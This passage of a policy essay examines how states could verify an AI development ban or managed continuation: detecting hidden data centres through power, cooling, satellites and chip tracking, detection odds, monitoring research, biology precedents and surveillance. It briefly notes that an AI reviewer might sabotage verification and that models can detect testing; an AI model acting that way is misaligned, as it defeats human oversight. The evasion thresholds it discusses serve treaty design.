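| Staff | Informants, interviews, job records | None for spying, consent for interviews | Small projects have few potential informants |

Scher and Thiergart rated verification methods by feasibility and preparation time. They rated the feasibility of human intelligence (spies and informants) as high and thought it could be ready in less than a year. They preferred tracking chips to searching for buildings partly because small sites use little power. A site with 5,000 H100 chips needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they thought this was probably too little to reveal the site.

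### Power, heat and construction

Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates the size of the largest data centres in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak performance. Its power estimates cover the computing equipment but not the cooling. The last column of the table divides one estimate by the other.

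| Data centre (2026) | Power | H100-equivalents | Power per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 81 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 | 83 MW |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 85 MW |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 127 MW |

Three of the four sites need about a third less power than H100s would, while New Carlisle needs nearly as much. Scher and Thiergart cited an estimate that chips' performance per watt improves 1.6-fold every year. The best site in the table has improved by about that much in total over the H100, which dates from 2022. Working data centres lag behind the newest chips, so power needs may fall further. For now, a hidden cluster equal to 100,000 H100s would need at least 80 MW.

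Electricity records help find data centres because a data centre's consumption hardly changes between day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, cold stores and some factories also draw steady power. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A steady load of 10 MW is therefore a good reason to investigate a building, though it is only weak evidence of what is inside.

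Satellites can sometimes detect the heat from a data centre. A Pulitzer Center investigation used 25 years of satellite images to show a heat island around one in Pando, Uruguay. But the investigators already knew where the data centre was, and searching a whole country for an unexplained warm patch would be much harder.

Cooling equipment is a better clue. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, though the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do, so a row of large towers beside a small building would look unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the kind of chillers found at hospitals and supermarkets.

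Epoch AI tracks the construction of data centres using satellite images taken over months or years. The images show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs, and whether the site has the backup generators and electrical substations typical of AI data centres. But Epoch usually has to learn of a site from news, rumours or existing databases before it looks at the images. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch acknowledged that some sites are too obscure to find this way, and that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that the sites in Epoch's catalogue hold only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch was looking only for large sites, and a government with more money and its own satellites should do better. Still, most of the sites missing from the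 catalogue belong to owners with no particular reason to hide them.

### Following the chips

Finding out who bought the chips is easier than finding out where they are. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

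The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic about what two cooperating governments could do. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to control AI hardware jointly. *Introducing Plan A*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports the group's estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, partly from the customer records of Nvidia and its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. The remaining 1.5 per cent of 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000. If these were H100s working together at half speed, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in about an hour.

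The group also estimated how much AI computing power China could divert if it began a year before the deal, assuming that both China's concealment and America's enforcement were competent. According to a reader's comment on the group's post *Additional research for Plan A*, the group estimated with 80 per cent confidence that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's total without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The post says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain. Both estimates concern chips missed at the outset, and neither gives the yearly chance of finding a project that is already running.

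The smuggling of advanced AI chips into China, despite US export restrictions, is a real-world test of how well investigators can track chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations pointed to nearly 300,000. If the median is right, investigators had found traces of just under half the smuggled chips, and if the highest figure is right, less than a fifth.

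The evidence for individual shipments can be very good. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that had been diverted to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. At the 2025 price of roughly $30,000 for an H100, that would buy about 450 chips, a tiny part of any of Epoch's estimates. A treaty that registered every chip at the factory should make new chips much easier to track, but it would not find the ones already smuggled.

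### The smallest site that anyone can find

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their main evidence is a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. In his sample, it found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. No known method reliably detects data centres below 10 MW. Spreading training over many small sites makes detection even harder.

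The floor also assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors could not rule out a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger one would be difficult to conceal. They stress that their figure rests on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. Four missed buildings are too few to estimate the limit precisely.

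The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires the registration of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. The smallest cluster that a search for buildings could detect is about 600 times larger, so such a search cannot enforce that limit, even if the estimate is far off. The treaty would have to rely on the chip register and on people willing to talk.

### Combining several methods

Several weak methods can be fairly strong together. As an illustration, suppose satellites have a 10 per cent chance of exposing a secret project in any year, chip records 15 per cent and informants 20 per cent. These inputs are invented. If the methods are independent, the project escapes all three only by escaping each one, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

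1 − (0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80) = 1 − 0.612 = 0.388, or 39 per cent.

Over three years, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.612³, or 77 per cent. At that rate, half of all such projects would be discovered within about 17 months. In the historical cases, the programmes that were discovered went undetected for a median of about eight years, which corresponds to a constant chance of only 8 per cent a year. Intelligence agencies and inspectors had several methods then too, so the illustrative figures may be too high.

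Baker and colleagues call their six layers of verification "largely independent", but that is doubtful. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and much intelligence work all need an insider to reveal something, so a small and loyal staff weakens all three at once. A small site also uses less power, needs less cooling and buys fewer chips, which similarly weakens other methods.

Detection methods can also be more effective in combination, as the exile group's announcement and the satellite images were at Natanz. A satellite search that is unlikely to succeed on its own may become very effective once an informant has named the town.

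The chances of discovery in different years may not be independent either. A project that survives its first year has probably been hidden well, so its chance of discovery in the second year is lower than average. Suppose that half of all projects are careless, with a 68 per cent chance of discovery each year, and half are careful, with a 10 per cent chance. The average chance in the first year is still 39 per cent, but after three years inspectors would have found only 62 per cent of the projects, and nearly all the survivors would be careful ones.

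| Illustrative assumption | Found within one year | Found within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Each method catches only what the others miss | 45% | 83% |
| Methods and years are independent | 39% | 77% |
| Some projects are much better hidden than others | 39% | 62% |
| Weaker methods catch only what the best one also catches | 20% | 49% |

A violator may also need much less than three years. If the chance of discovery holds steady at 39 per cent a year, it is 22 per cent within six months and 4 per cent within one month.

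### False alarms

A method that finds most illicit sites can still produce mostly false alarms, because there are so many lawful sites. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors screen 500 sites, of which 2 are illicit, with a method that flags 90 per cent of illicit sites and 5 per cent of lawful ones. On average, they would flag about 25 lawful sites and about 2 illicit ones.

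- Illicit sites flagged: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8
- Lawful sites flagged: 498 × 0.05 = 24.9

The inspectors would have a list of about 27 sites, of which about 2 would be illicit. A government that accused the owner of any one site on the list would be wrong about 14 times in 15. There would also be a 19 per cent chance that the list omitted at least one illicit site.

A second test improves the list considerably. The calculation is simplest in odds:

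odds after the test = odds before × (share of illicit sites flagged ÷ share of lawful sites flagged)

The odds that a site is illicit start at 2 to 498. Failing this test multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18, which makes them 36 to 498. Failing a second test of the same quality would multiply them by 18 again, to 648 to 498, so slightly more than half of the sites that failed both tests would be illicit. About three sites would remain on the list, but an illicit site would have only an 81 per cent chance of failing both tests.

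The second test must make different mistakes from the first, though. A cryptocurrency mine can look suspicious in both electricity records and heat images, so comparing them would do little to clear it. An inspector who looked inside would see what kind of chips it had.

The number of lawful sites matters more as the agreement covers smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, the power needed for about 100 H100-equivalents. If inspectors screened 30,000 sites with the same illustrative test, they would flag about 1,500 to find the same two. In practice, the test would also be much less accurate on sites that small, since even the 10 MW sites are close to the limit of detection.

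### How the two strategies change the search

A ban should make a secret AI project easier to find by leaving fewer lawful data centres to hide it among, but even a ban on every large AI cluster would leave most data centres open. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate from 2024 that AI accounted for less than 20 per cent of the electricity used by data centres. The rest went to ordinary computing for banks, shops, governments and the internet.

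The next table applies the same invented detection rates to different numbers of sites, always including 2 illicit ones. The illustrative assumptions are that AI occupies one site in five and that the total grows by 20 per cent a year under continued development.

| Illustrative case | Sites to screen | Sites flagged | Share of flagged sites that are illicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all large data centres close | 50 | 4 | 43% |
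| AI clusters close, ordinary data centres stay open | 400 | 22 | 8% |
| AI development halts, existing services continue | 500 | 27 | 7% |
| AI development continues for five years | 1,244 | 64 | 3% |

Only the first case makes the search much easier, and no government is likely to accept it. The draft by Scher and colleagues belongs in the third row because it would halt dangerous development while preserving current AI applications. On these figures, a secret project would be only slightly easier to find in the first year under that draft than under an agreement that let development continue. The gap would widen as companies built more data centres.

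Registration can reduce the number of unexplained buildings under either strategy. Once inspectors have visited a bank's data centre and found no AI chips, they can concentrate on other sites. Checking a large number of lawful sites takes time and money, but an undeclared hall full of AI chips would violate a licensing system that required registration as well as a ban.

The larger difference is in the supply of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors need to search for hidden stocks only when the agreement begins. A ban that also closed the chip factories would come closest to meeting that condition, and a hidden project would then struggle to replace failed chips. If production continues, small losses add up. If factories made 10 million AI chips a year and 0.5 per cent went missing, a secret buyer could collect 50,000 a year, enough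 for a large cluster within two years. These figures are also illustrative, but the smuggling into China suggests that such losses are possible where controls are weak.

A hidden cluster of a given size matters less if development continues. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the capacity of the leading data centre in mid-2024 at 100,000 H100-equivalents. A secret site of that size would now have less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity, but under a ban on large clusters it might be the most powerful AI data centre in the world.

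## Monitoring research, and who could do it

Research is much harder to monitor than production. By searching for chips and large buildings, inspectors can find a site where someone is training a forbidden model, but not a researcher who has worked out how to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power. Such improvements weaken any cap on compute, which is why Scher and colleagues restricted research in their draft treaty.

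Research is harder to monitor than weapons production. A weapons plant has deliveries, stocks and waste that inspectors can check, while a researcher can work almost anywhere with notes, code and a modest amount of equipment. Most research is also legal, and forbidden experiments use the same tools as permitted ones.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines the problem for AI in the most detail. Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft treaty, leaves open which research states should forbid and asks how they could check that the research had stopped. He cites Peter Barnett's study of the innovations used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett found that about half of the innovations had required fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP, to develop.

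Eight H100s at half speed would take about three days to perform 10²¹ FLOP in the 16-bit format common in training, or half that time at lower precision. The cluster and the run would both be below the draft treaty's limits, so half of these innovations would have fallen outside it. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

The finding is less discouraging than it looks, because Barnett started from ideas that had worked, while a hidden team would also have to test ideas that fail. Engineers report that many ideas succeed in small experiments and fail in large ones. The benefits of some of the most important innovations also vary with scale. A team with eight chips could therefore collect promising ideas, but it would need a larger and more visible cluster to learn which of them matter.

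Inspectors could check the training code on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. This could stop a violator from developing an idea in secret and then using a registered data centre to exploit it. It would not stop a violator who had a secret data centre large enough to do both.

The number of people to watch is more manageable. Estimates range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading AI companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable. An intelligence service could keep track of that many people, though hardly of tens of millions.

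### Scher's 28 mechanisms

Scher considered three kinds of violator. The first is a state with a well-guarded secret project. The second is an established AI company, which is highly capable but generally obeys the law. The third is a rogue academic or a poorly funded group, perhaps with ideological motives, who would make slow progress unless they found a new approach to AI. He then listed 28 mechanisms, grouped by target.

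| Target | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, monitoring software, review of research plans and papers |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, checks on what people use AI models for |
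| The spread of dangerous tools and knowledge | 3 | Security for secret methods and for AI models that could do AI research |

Seventeen of the 28 mechanisms concern organisations or chips already under supervision, although Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem. Five are not verification in the usual sense. One of these is a public declaration by national leaders that joining a secret project is a serious offence, even under orders. Scher ranked the mechanisms by informally judging their costs and benefits. Several need much more development before anyone can use them.

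He expects the law itself to prevent much of the research. If research became a crime, most companies would obey, investors would leave and the work would carry a stigma. He guesses that research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative.

The effect would depend on how progress responds to research effort. At the recent rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. The next table illustrates two cases. In the first, the rate of progress falls in proportion to effort. In the second, it falls only with the square root of effort, because the remaining researchers duplicate less of each other's work and may be the most committed.

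| Research effort remaining | Time until 10²² FLOP does what once took 10²⁴, if progress is proportional to effort | The same, if progress follows the square root of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | just over 4 years | just over 4 years |
| 10% | 42 years | 13 years |
| 1% | about 420 years | 42 years |

Even 13 years would be a large gain for the parties. But the guess is an average, and a criminal law does little to deter a project the government itself has ordered. A tenth of today's effort inside one secret programme would be far more dangerous than the same effort scattered among hobbyists.

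### The possible monitors

| Monitor | What it can see | Whom it answers to | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence services | Messages, payments, recruitment, travel | Their own government | Others cannot check the findings |
| International inspectorate | Places and people it has a right to visit or question | Member states | It has to know where to go |
| Funders and journals | Plans and results that researchers submit | Governments, foundations, publishers | Private and secret work never reaches them |
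| Suppliers | Orders, designs, customers | Their owners and national law | They rarely know how customers use a product |
| Evaluators inside companies | Daily work, code, unreleased models | Whoever appoints them | They see one company and may grow too close to it |
| Colleagues | Intentions and unrecorded work | Their employer, the law, their conscience | Fear, loyalty or complicity keeps them quiet |
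| Automated review | Code and AI use on connected machines | Whoever builds and runs it | Users can deceive or bypass it |

Intelligence services can learn a lot from what scientists publish and what they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. The IAEA still collects scientific literature as part of its safeguards. Intelligence services can also look for unusual hiring or chip rentals, starting with the people and organisations most capable of forbidden work. Scher thinks intelligence services and whistleblowers would be the most effective means of finding covert projects. Arms-control treaties since 1972 have forbidden the parties to interfere with each other's satellites and other technical means of verification. Research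 monitoring would rely more on spies, whom these treaties don't protect.

International inspectors could show their evidence to everyone. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may interview staff, and Scher suggests adding search warrants from an international judge whom the host country has accepted. Searches can succeed because research is difficult and researchers keep records. The inspectors would need enough expertise to recognise a new idea, and governments would have to be willing to send them. In 29 years, no member of the chemical convention has used its right to request a challenge inspection.

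Lie detectors would be a poor substitute for evidence. In 2003 the US National Research Council described a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that includes ten spies. A polygraph sensitive enough to catch eight of them would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. Testing tens of thousands of AI researchers would produce several times as many false suspects. Scher would use weak signals only to prompt further investigation.

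Funders can stop a project before it starts. An agreement could extend this power by requiring high-risk organisations to register their research plans with the verifiers. A forbidden experiment would then mean either that reviewers had misjudged the plan or that somebody had evaded them, so it would be harder to excuse. Reviewers would still have to predict where the research might lead. Journal editors see the results only after the experiment is over, and AI researchers often release their code before any editor sees it. American law is stricter about nuclear weapons, since it automatically classifies information about their design, whoever comes up with it.

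Suppliers are best placed to monitor research on chips. Designers of advanced chips rely on software from a few firms, such as Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, and on a handful of manufacturers who see the designs. For research on algorithms, the main suppliers are the companies that sell or rent out computing power. Cloud companies already offer tools to detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining, which is repetitive and distinctive. It is much harder to tell whether a small training experiment serves a forbidden purpose. A company that sells a chip may also never see it again.

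Outside evaluators who work inside an AI company could see far more. Scher's model is the American nuclear regulator, which has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also restrict their access or dismiss them, whereas a nuclear plant cannot dismiss its inspectors, who work for an agency that can shut it down.

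Even resident inspectors miss problems. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, leaking acid ate through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid before workers found the hole in 2002. The inspector general of the US nuclear regulator concluded that the regulator had let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection largely to spare the owner the cost. Evaluators in an AI company would face similar pressure, and their task would be harder because an idea leaves no comparable physical evidence. They could test whether the company's models had improved more than the rules should allow. But nobody can predict a model's abilities precisely from what went into it, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a surprising result would justify only a closer look.

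Colleagues may know about unrecorded work. To encourage them to report it, Scher suggests rewards like those of the SEC, the American financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the monetary sanctions it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He would also consider asylum for whistleblowers and their families. A state with a secret project would not pay such sanctions, however, so the other parties would have to fund the rewards.

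Larger projects have more potential informants. If each member of a staff of n had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 10 per cent for ten people and 63 per cent for a hundred. The 1 per cent is invented, and it is far too high for a police state. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet went about 14 years before Pasechnik defected.

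For declared organisations, Scher prefers automated review. An AI system would read a company's code, experiment logs and documents, and tell inspectors only what bears on compliance, such as that a program contains a new training algorithm, so the company could keep its other secrets. Inspectors would still need proof that the system had reviewed all the code and that nobody had manipulated the system. Scher also notes that the system itself might try to sabotage verification. Rival states would have to agree on whose AI does the reviewing, which may be harder than agreeing on inspectors.

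### When AI systems do the research

AI companies are trying to automate their own research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement enters into force. Capable enough AI would remove one of the main constraints on a secret project, which is the need for human experts, and leave only the need for chips. A government could run as many copies of an AI researcher as its hardware allowed, and smaller models could run on consumer hardware. The copies would not defect or leak information at conferences. Whistleblowers, interviews and watch lists would therefore be much less useful for monitoring.

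Automation would also make some monitoring easier. Reading everything an AI system writes raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading a scientist's messages. Many AI companies already check whether their models are being used for forbidden purposes, and Scher thinks adding AI research to those purposes would be fairly simple. Proving to outsiders that the screening covers everything would be much harder. Users could also disguise their requests. And because running a model takes relatively few chips, inspectors would have to monitor nearly all chips.

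A stricter system would allow chips to run only approved models. The closest precedent is the software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which Scher says has a poor record. States could instead try to prevent the development of AI that can do AI research. His example combines a 5 per cent limit on computer code in a model's training data with a maximum score on tests of research skill. But evaluators can't yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do.

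The timing of a ban therefore matters a great deal. If states ban further development before such systems exist, they will have no automated researchers to guard. Under managed continuation, companies would build them legally, and a thief who stole one copy could use it to do the work of a research department. A late ban would have the same problem because the draft treaty lets companies keep running existing models, so inspectors would have to monitor the use of those models under either strategy.

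### Three cases from biology

Biologists and their governments have already tried several of these monitors. In 2011 two research teams, both using American government money, made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The government's biosecurity advisers asked the journals to withhold the details, then accepted revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012. The teams had already made the viruses, so the journals and advisers could argue only about publication.

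In October 2014 the US government paused funding for gain-of-function experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. The pause halted about 20 projects, though officials later exempted roughly half of them. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and introduced case-by-case review, moving from a temporary halt to continuation under control. Only a handful of projects reached the review panel over the next few years, partly because the agency that funded the research also decided which proposals to refer.

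Funders also depend on what scientists tell them. In 2021 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) told Congress that EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit it funded, had failed to report promptly on an experiment at its partner laboratory in Wuhan, in which mice infected with a modified bat coronavirus became sicker than those given the unmodified virus. EcoHealth disputed this. The NIH asked for the laboratory's notebooks but never received them. It could cut off funding but had no power to search a laboratory in China.

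A broader American policy was due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Donald Trump instead ordered another pause on funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy within 120 days, but the deadline passed without one. He also asked for a plan to cover research without federal funding. Hughes had pointed out this gap in 2007, when the government's biosecurity advice applied only to federally funded facilities. Over more than a decade, the United States had twice stopped the work and twice planned to resume it under review, but had not established control over privately funded laboratories.

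The Chinese scientist He Jiankui evaded a different set of monitors. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, against Chinese guidelines. The work required only a small team, ordinary laboratory supplies and a fertility clinic. A Chinese court later found that his team had forged the ethics approval and sentenced him to three years in prison.

Several foreign scientists had known or suspected what He was planning. When one of them, a Nobel laureate who advised He's company, was told of a pregnancy, he replied that he disapproved but remained an adviser. The scientists had no obvious international office to report their concerns to, and in 2021 a World Health Organization expert committee recommended a confidential reporting channel. A journalist exposed the experiment after finding it in a public register of clinical trials, where He's team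 had entered it that month. He wanted recognition and planned to publish, but a state developing a weapon would have no reason to register its work.

The third case concerns mirror life, which does not exist yet. Many biological molecules can take two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same set of forms. Scientists could in principle build a bacterium entirely from the opposite set. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might be unable to infect it. In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating such organisms. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of them had considered creating mirror life a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had been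 one of four principal investigators on a major American grant for mirror-cell research.

*AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, an opinion article in Mint, argues that the voluntary halt has held because of five conditions: the scientists agreed that nobody could contain the harm, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous work, the field was small, no state was racing to be first, and the pioneers were willing to stop. AI lacks most of these conditions. But the halt has not faced a serious test, because nobody can build a mirror organism yet. The scientists thought in 2024 that it was at least a decade away, and Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates 10 to 30 years.

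Monitoring is also mostly missing. According to RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories*, there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which to monitor. The decision is difficult because individual mirror molecules could make useful, long-lasting drugs, so nearly everyone wants to permit research on them. John Glass, a synthetic biologist, called mirror life "a very, very bad idea" and said almost everybody agreed. Yet Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, found that preventing it was proving harder than one might think. The Straits Times article recommends that suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. Suppliers could be unusually effective if they also watched for bulk orders of mirror-image components, which have few other uses.

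### Watching everyone

If a technology needs neither rare equipment nor a large team, every monitor discussed so far could fail. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered this possibility in a 2019 paper, which *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) examines at length. Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagined a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials.

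Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, civilisation will at some point become extremely likely to be devastated, unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, police cannot reliably stop every small group, and states cannot reliably solve global problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

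Bostrom rejected giving up technology in general as unrealistic and ruinous. He thought it sensible to avoid particular branches, such as easier ways to enrich uranium, though this might only buy time. Punishment would not deter people who are willing to die. Halving their number might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, he thought, because nobody knows whether a disaster would require one such person or thousands. He concluded that only extremely effective preventive policing, together with strong global governance, could protect against the whole range of dangers.

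Bostrom illustrated such policing by imagining that everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI programs analyse the recordings and alert officers to anything suspicious. He calculated that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world economic output. He acknowledged that the system could protect despots from rebellion, and he did not say whether the world should build it. He presented it as a way to make further technological development safe, so the privacy objection applies to managed continuation as well as to a ban.

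Drexler made a similar point in 1986, writing that only universal policing "on a totalitarian scale" could stop independent development of nanotechnology indefinitely. He thought such policing, if run by anything like a modern government, would be "a cure roughly as dangerous as the disease". He also doubted that people would stay perfectly vigilant forever. Bostrom would answer that machines can do most of the watching, which deals with fatigue but concentrates power further.

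Other critics questioned whether the choice is so stark. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warned against relying too much on governance. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argued that researchers should map possible technologies in advance. States could then avoid the dangerous ones without watching everybody. But such a map would also be useful to an attacker. Nielsen worries that merely naming a dangerous technology can help bring it about, and thinks that early warnings about AI inspired some of the founders of today's leading AI companies.

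Ćirković also argued that totalitarian rule creates some of the people who want to destroy civilisation, so pervasive policing could enlarge the group it is supposed to stop. He offers little evidence of how large this effect is. If Bostrom is right that halving the group would barely reduce the risk, then doubling it would barely increase the risk. Ćirković's argument matters most if a disaster would require many such people acting separately.

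Nielsen found Bostrom's proposal alarming but asked whether surveillance could be compatible with liberty. He noted that Apple, Google and the American intelligence services know far more about people than the East German secret police did, yet seem to have done much less harm. He suggested working towards "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats and come with very strong guarantees of freedom and privacy. He had no design for it, but pointed out that past systems had little outside oversight, which leaves obvious room for improvement. The guarantees would also have to hold after a change of government, since the new rulers would inherit the surveillance system.

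AI research does not yet require anything this extreme. It still depends on specialised chips and perhaps tens of thousands of people, so states could confine the closest monitoring to those chips and people. The people could still be monitored severely. Scher's list includes monitoring software on their work devices and secure offices that ban phones. He warns that governments could misuse such measures to repress opponents or suppress legitimate research.

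States would need wider surveillance as the required chips and expertise became more common. Unrestricted research would speed up that spread. A ban would delay it, but states would have to keep monitoring for as long as the ban lasted.

### Keeping the experts in view

Managed continuation makes experts easier to monitor because it keeps them in known jobs. They publish, change employers and go to conferences, and they hold licences that can be revoked. Flyorov could draw conclusions from the silence of American physicists because physicists normally published. If a ban had already silenced the whole field, he could have inferred nothing from a few more missing names.

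A ban can also make witnesses more reluctant to come forward. Once research is a crime, anyone who took part must confess in order to report it, so an agreement would need to offer an amnesty. Drexler warned that trying to suppress research would alienate scientists who were themselves concerned about the dangers. Experts who lose their jobs are another risk, because other states may hire them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia tried to prevent this by setting up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists for civilian work.

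A narrow ban avoids much of this. Biologists who stop working on mirror organisms can still study mirror molecules, and because they called for the ban themselves, they have good reason to report a colleague who breaks it. The draft AI treaty would require a larger sacrifice. Some research would remain legal, but many of the AI companies' most skilled researchers would lose the work they were best at, and few have asked for that.

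Continued development trains new experts every year, so the number of people to watch keeps growing, whereas expertise might fade under a long ban. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons depends partly on skills that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down, so those skills could disappear if a generation doesn't practice them. AI researchers have such skills too, but much more of their knowledge is in published papers and code that anyone can keep.

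## Judging a violation and responding to it

Governments that receive evidence of a violation have to decide whether the evidence is good enough and how to respond. Most agreements describe inspections in detail but leave these decisions to a vote or to each member's own judgement.

### Who decides that the evidence is enough

IAEA staff report what they find, and a Board of Governors from 35 member states votes on whether a country is in "non-compliance". Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, notes that neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the safeguards agreements contain the term, and that the Board has never agreed on a definition. The vagueness helps the Board deal with unusual cases, but it also lets other governments present a finding of non-compliance as proof of a secret weapons programme, when the country may only have withheld information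 about its nuclear material.

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 before weapons inspectors had finished their work. In November 2002 the Security Council had given Iraq a final opportunity to disarm, and inspectors returned that month after nearly four years away. The team looking for chemical and biological weapons and missiles carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. It found some missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. On 7 March the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and that documents about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The chief weapons inspector, Hans Blix, said the remaining work would take months. The United States and Britain could not win enough votes for a resolution authorising force, and they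 invaded on 20 March.

Iraq secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records, so it could not show what had happened to them. Governments that remembered its earlier cheating took each gap in the records as a sign of more cheating. The inspections and sanctions of the 1990s had disarmed Iraq, but Iraq could no longer provide the only proof its accusers would have accepted.

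No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, the procedure meant to settle such suspicions. The procedure is quite strong, since the Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. But an accuser must explain its suspicion, which may expose an informant, and it can expect a request for an inspection in return. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspected state will claim they cleared it. The United States has publicly accused several members of violations without asking for an inspection. Even when Syria's declaration was plainly incomplete, members relied on other investigations, and in 2021 they suspended its voting rights.

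A dispute over a suspected Chinese nuclear test has dragged on because inspectors have no right to visit the site. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, an American undersecretary of state, accused China in February 2026 of conducting an explosive test on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden its tests by decoupling, or setting off the device in a large underground cavity to weaken the shock. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests, as President Trump had said it would.

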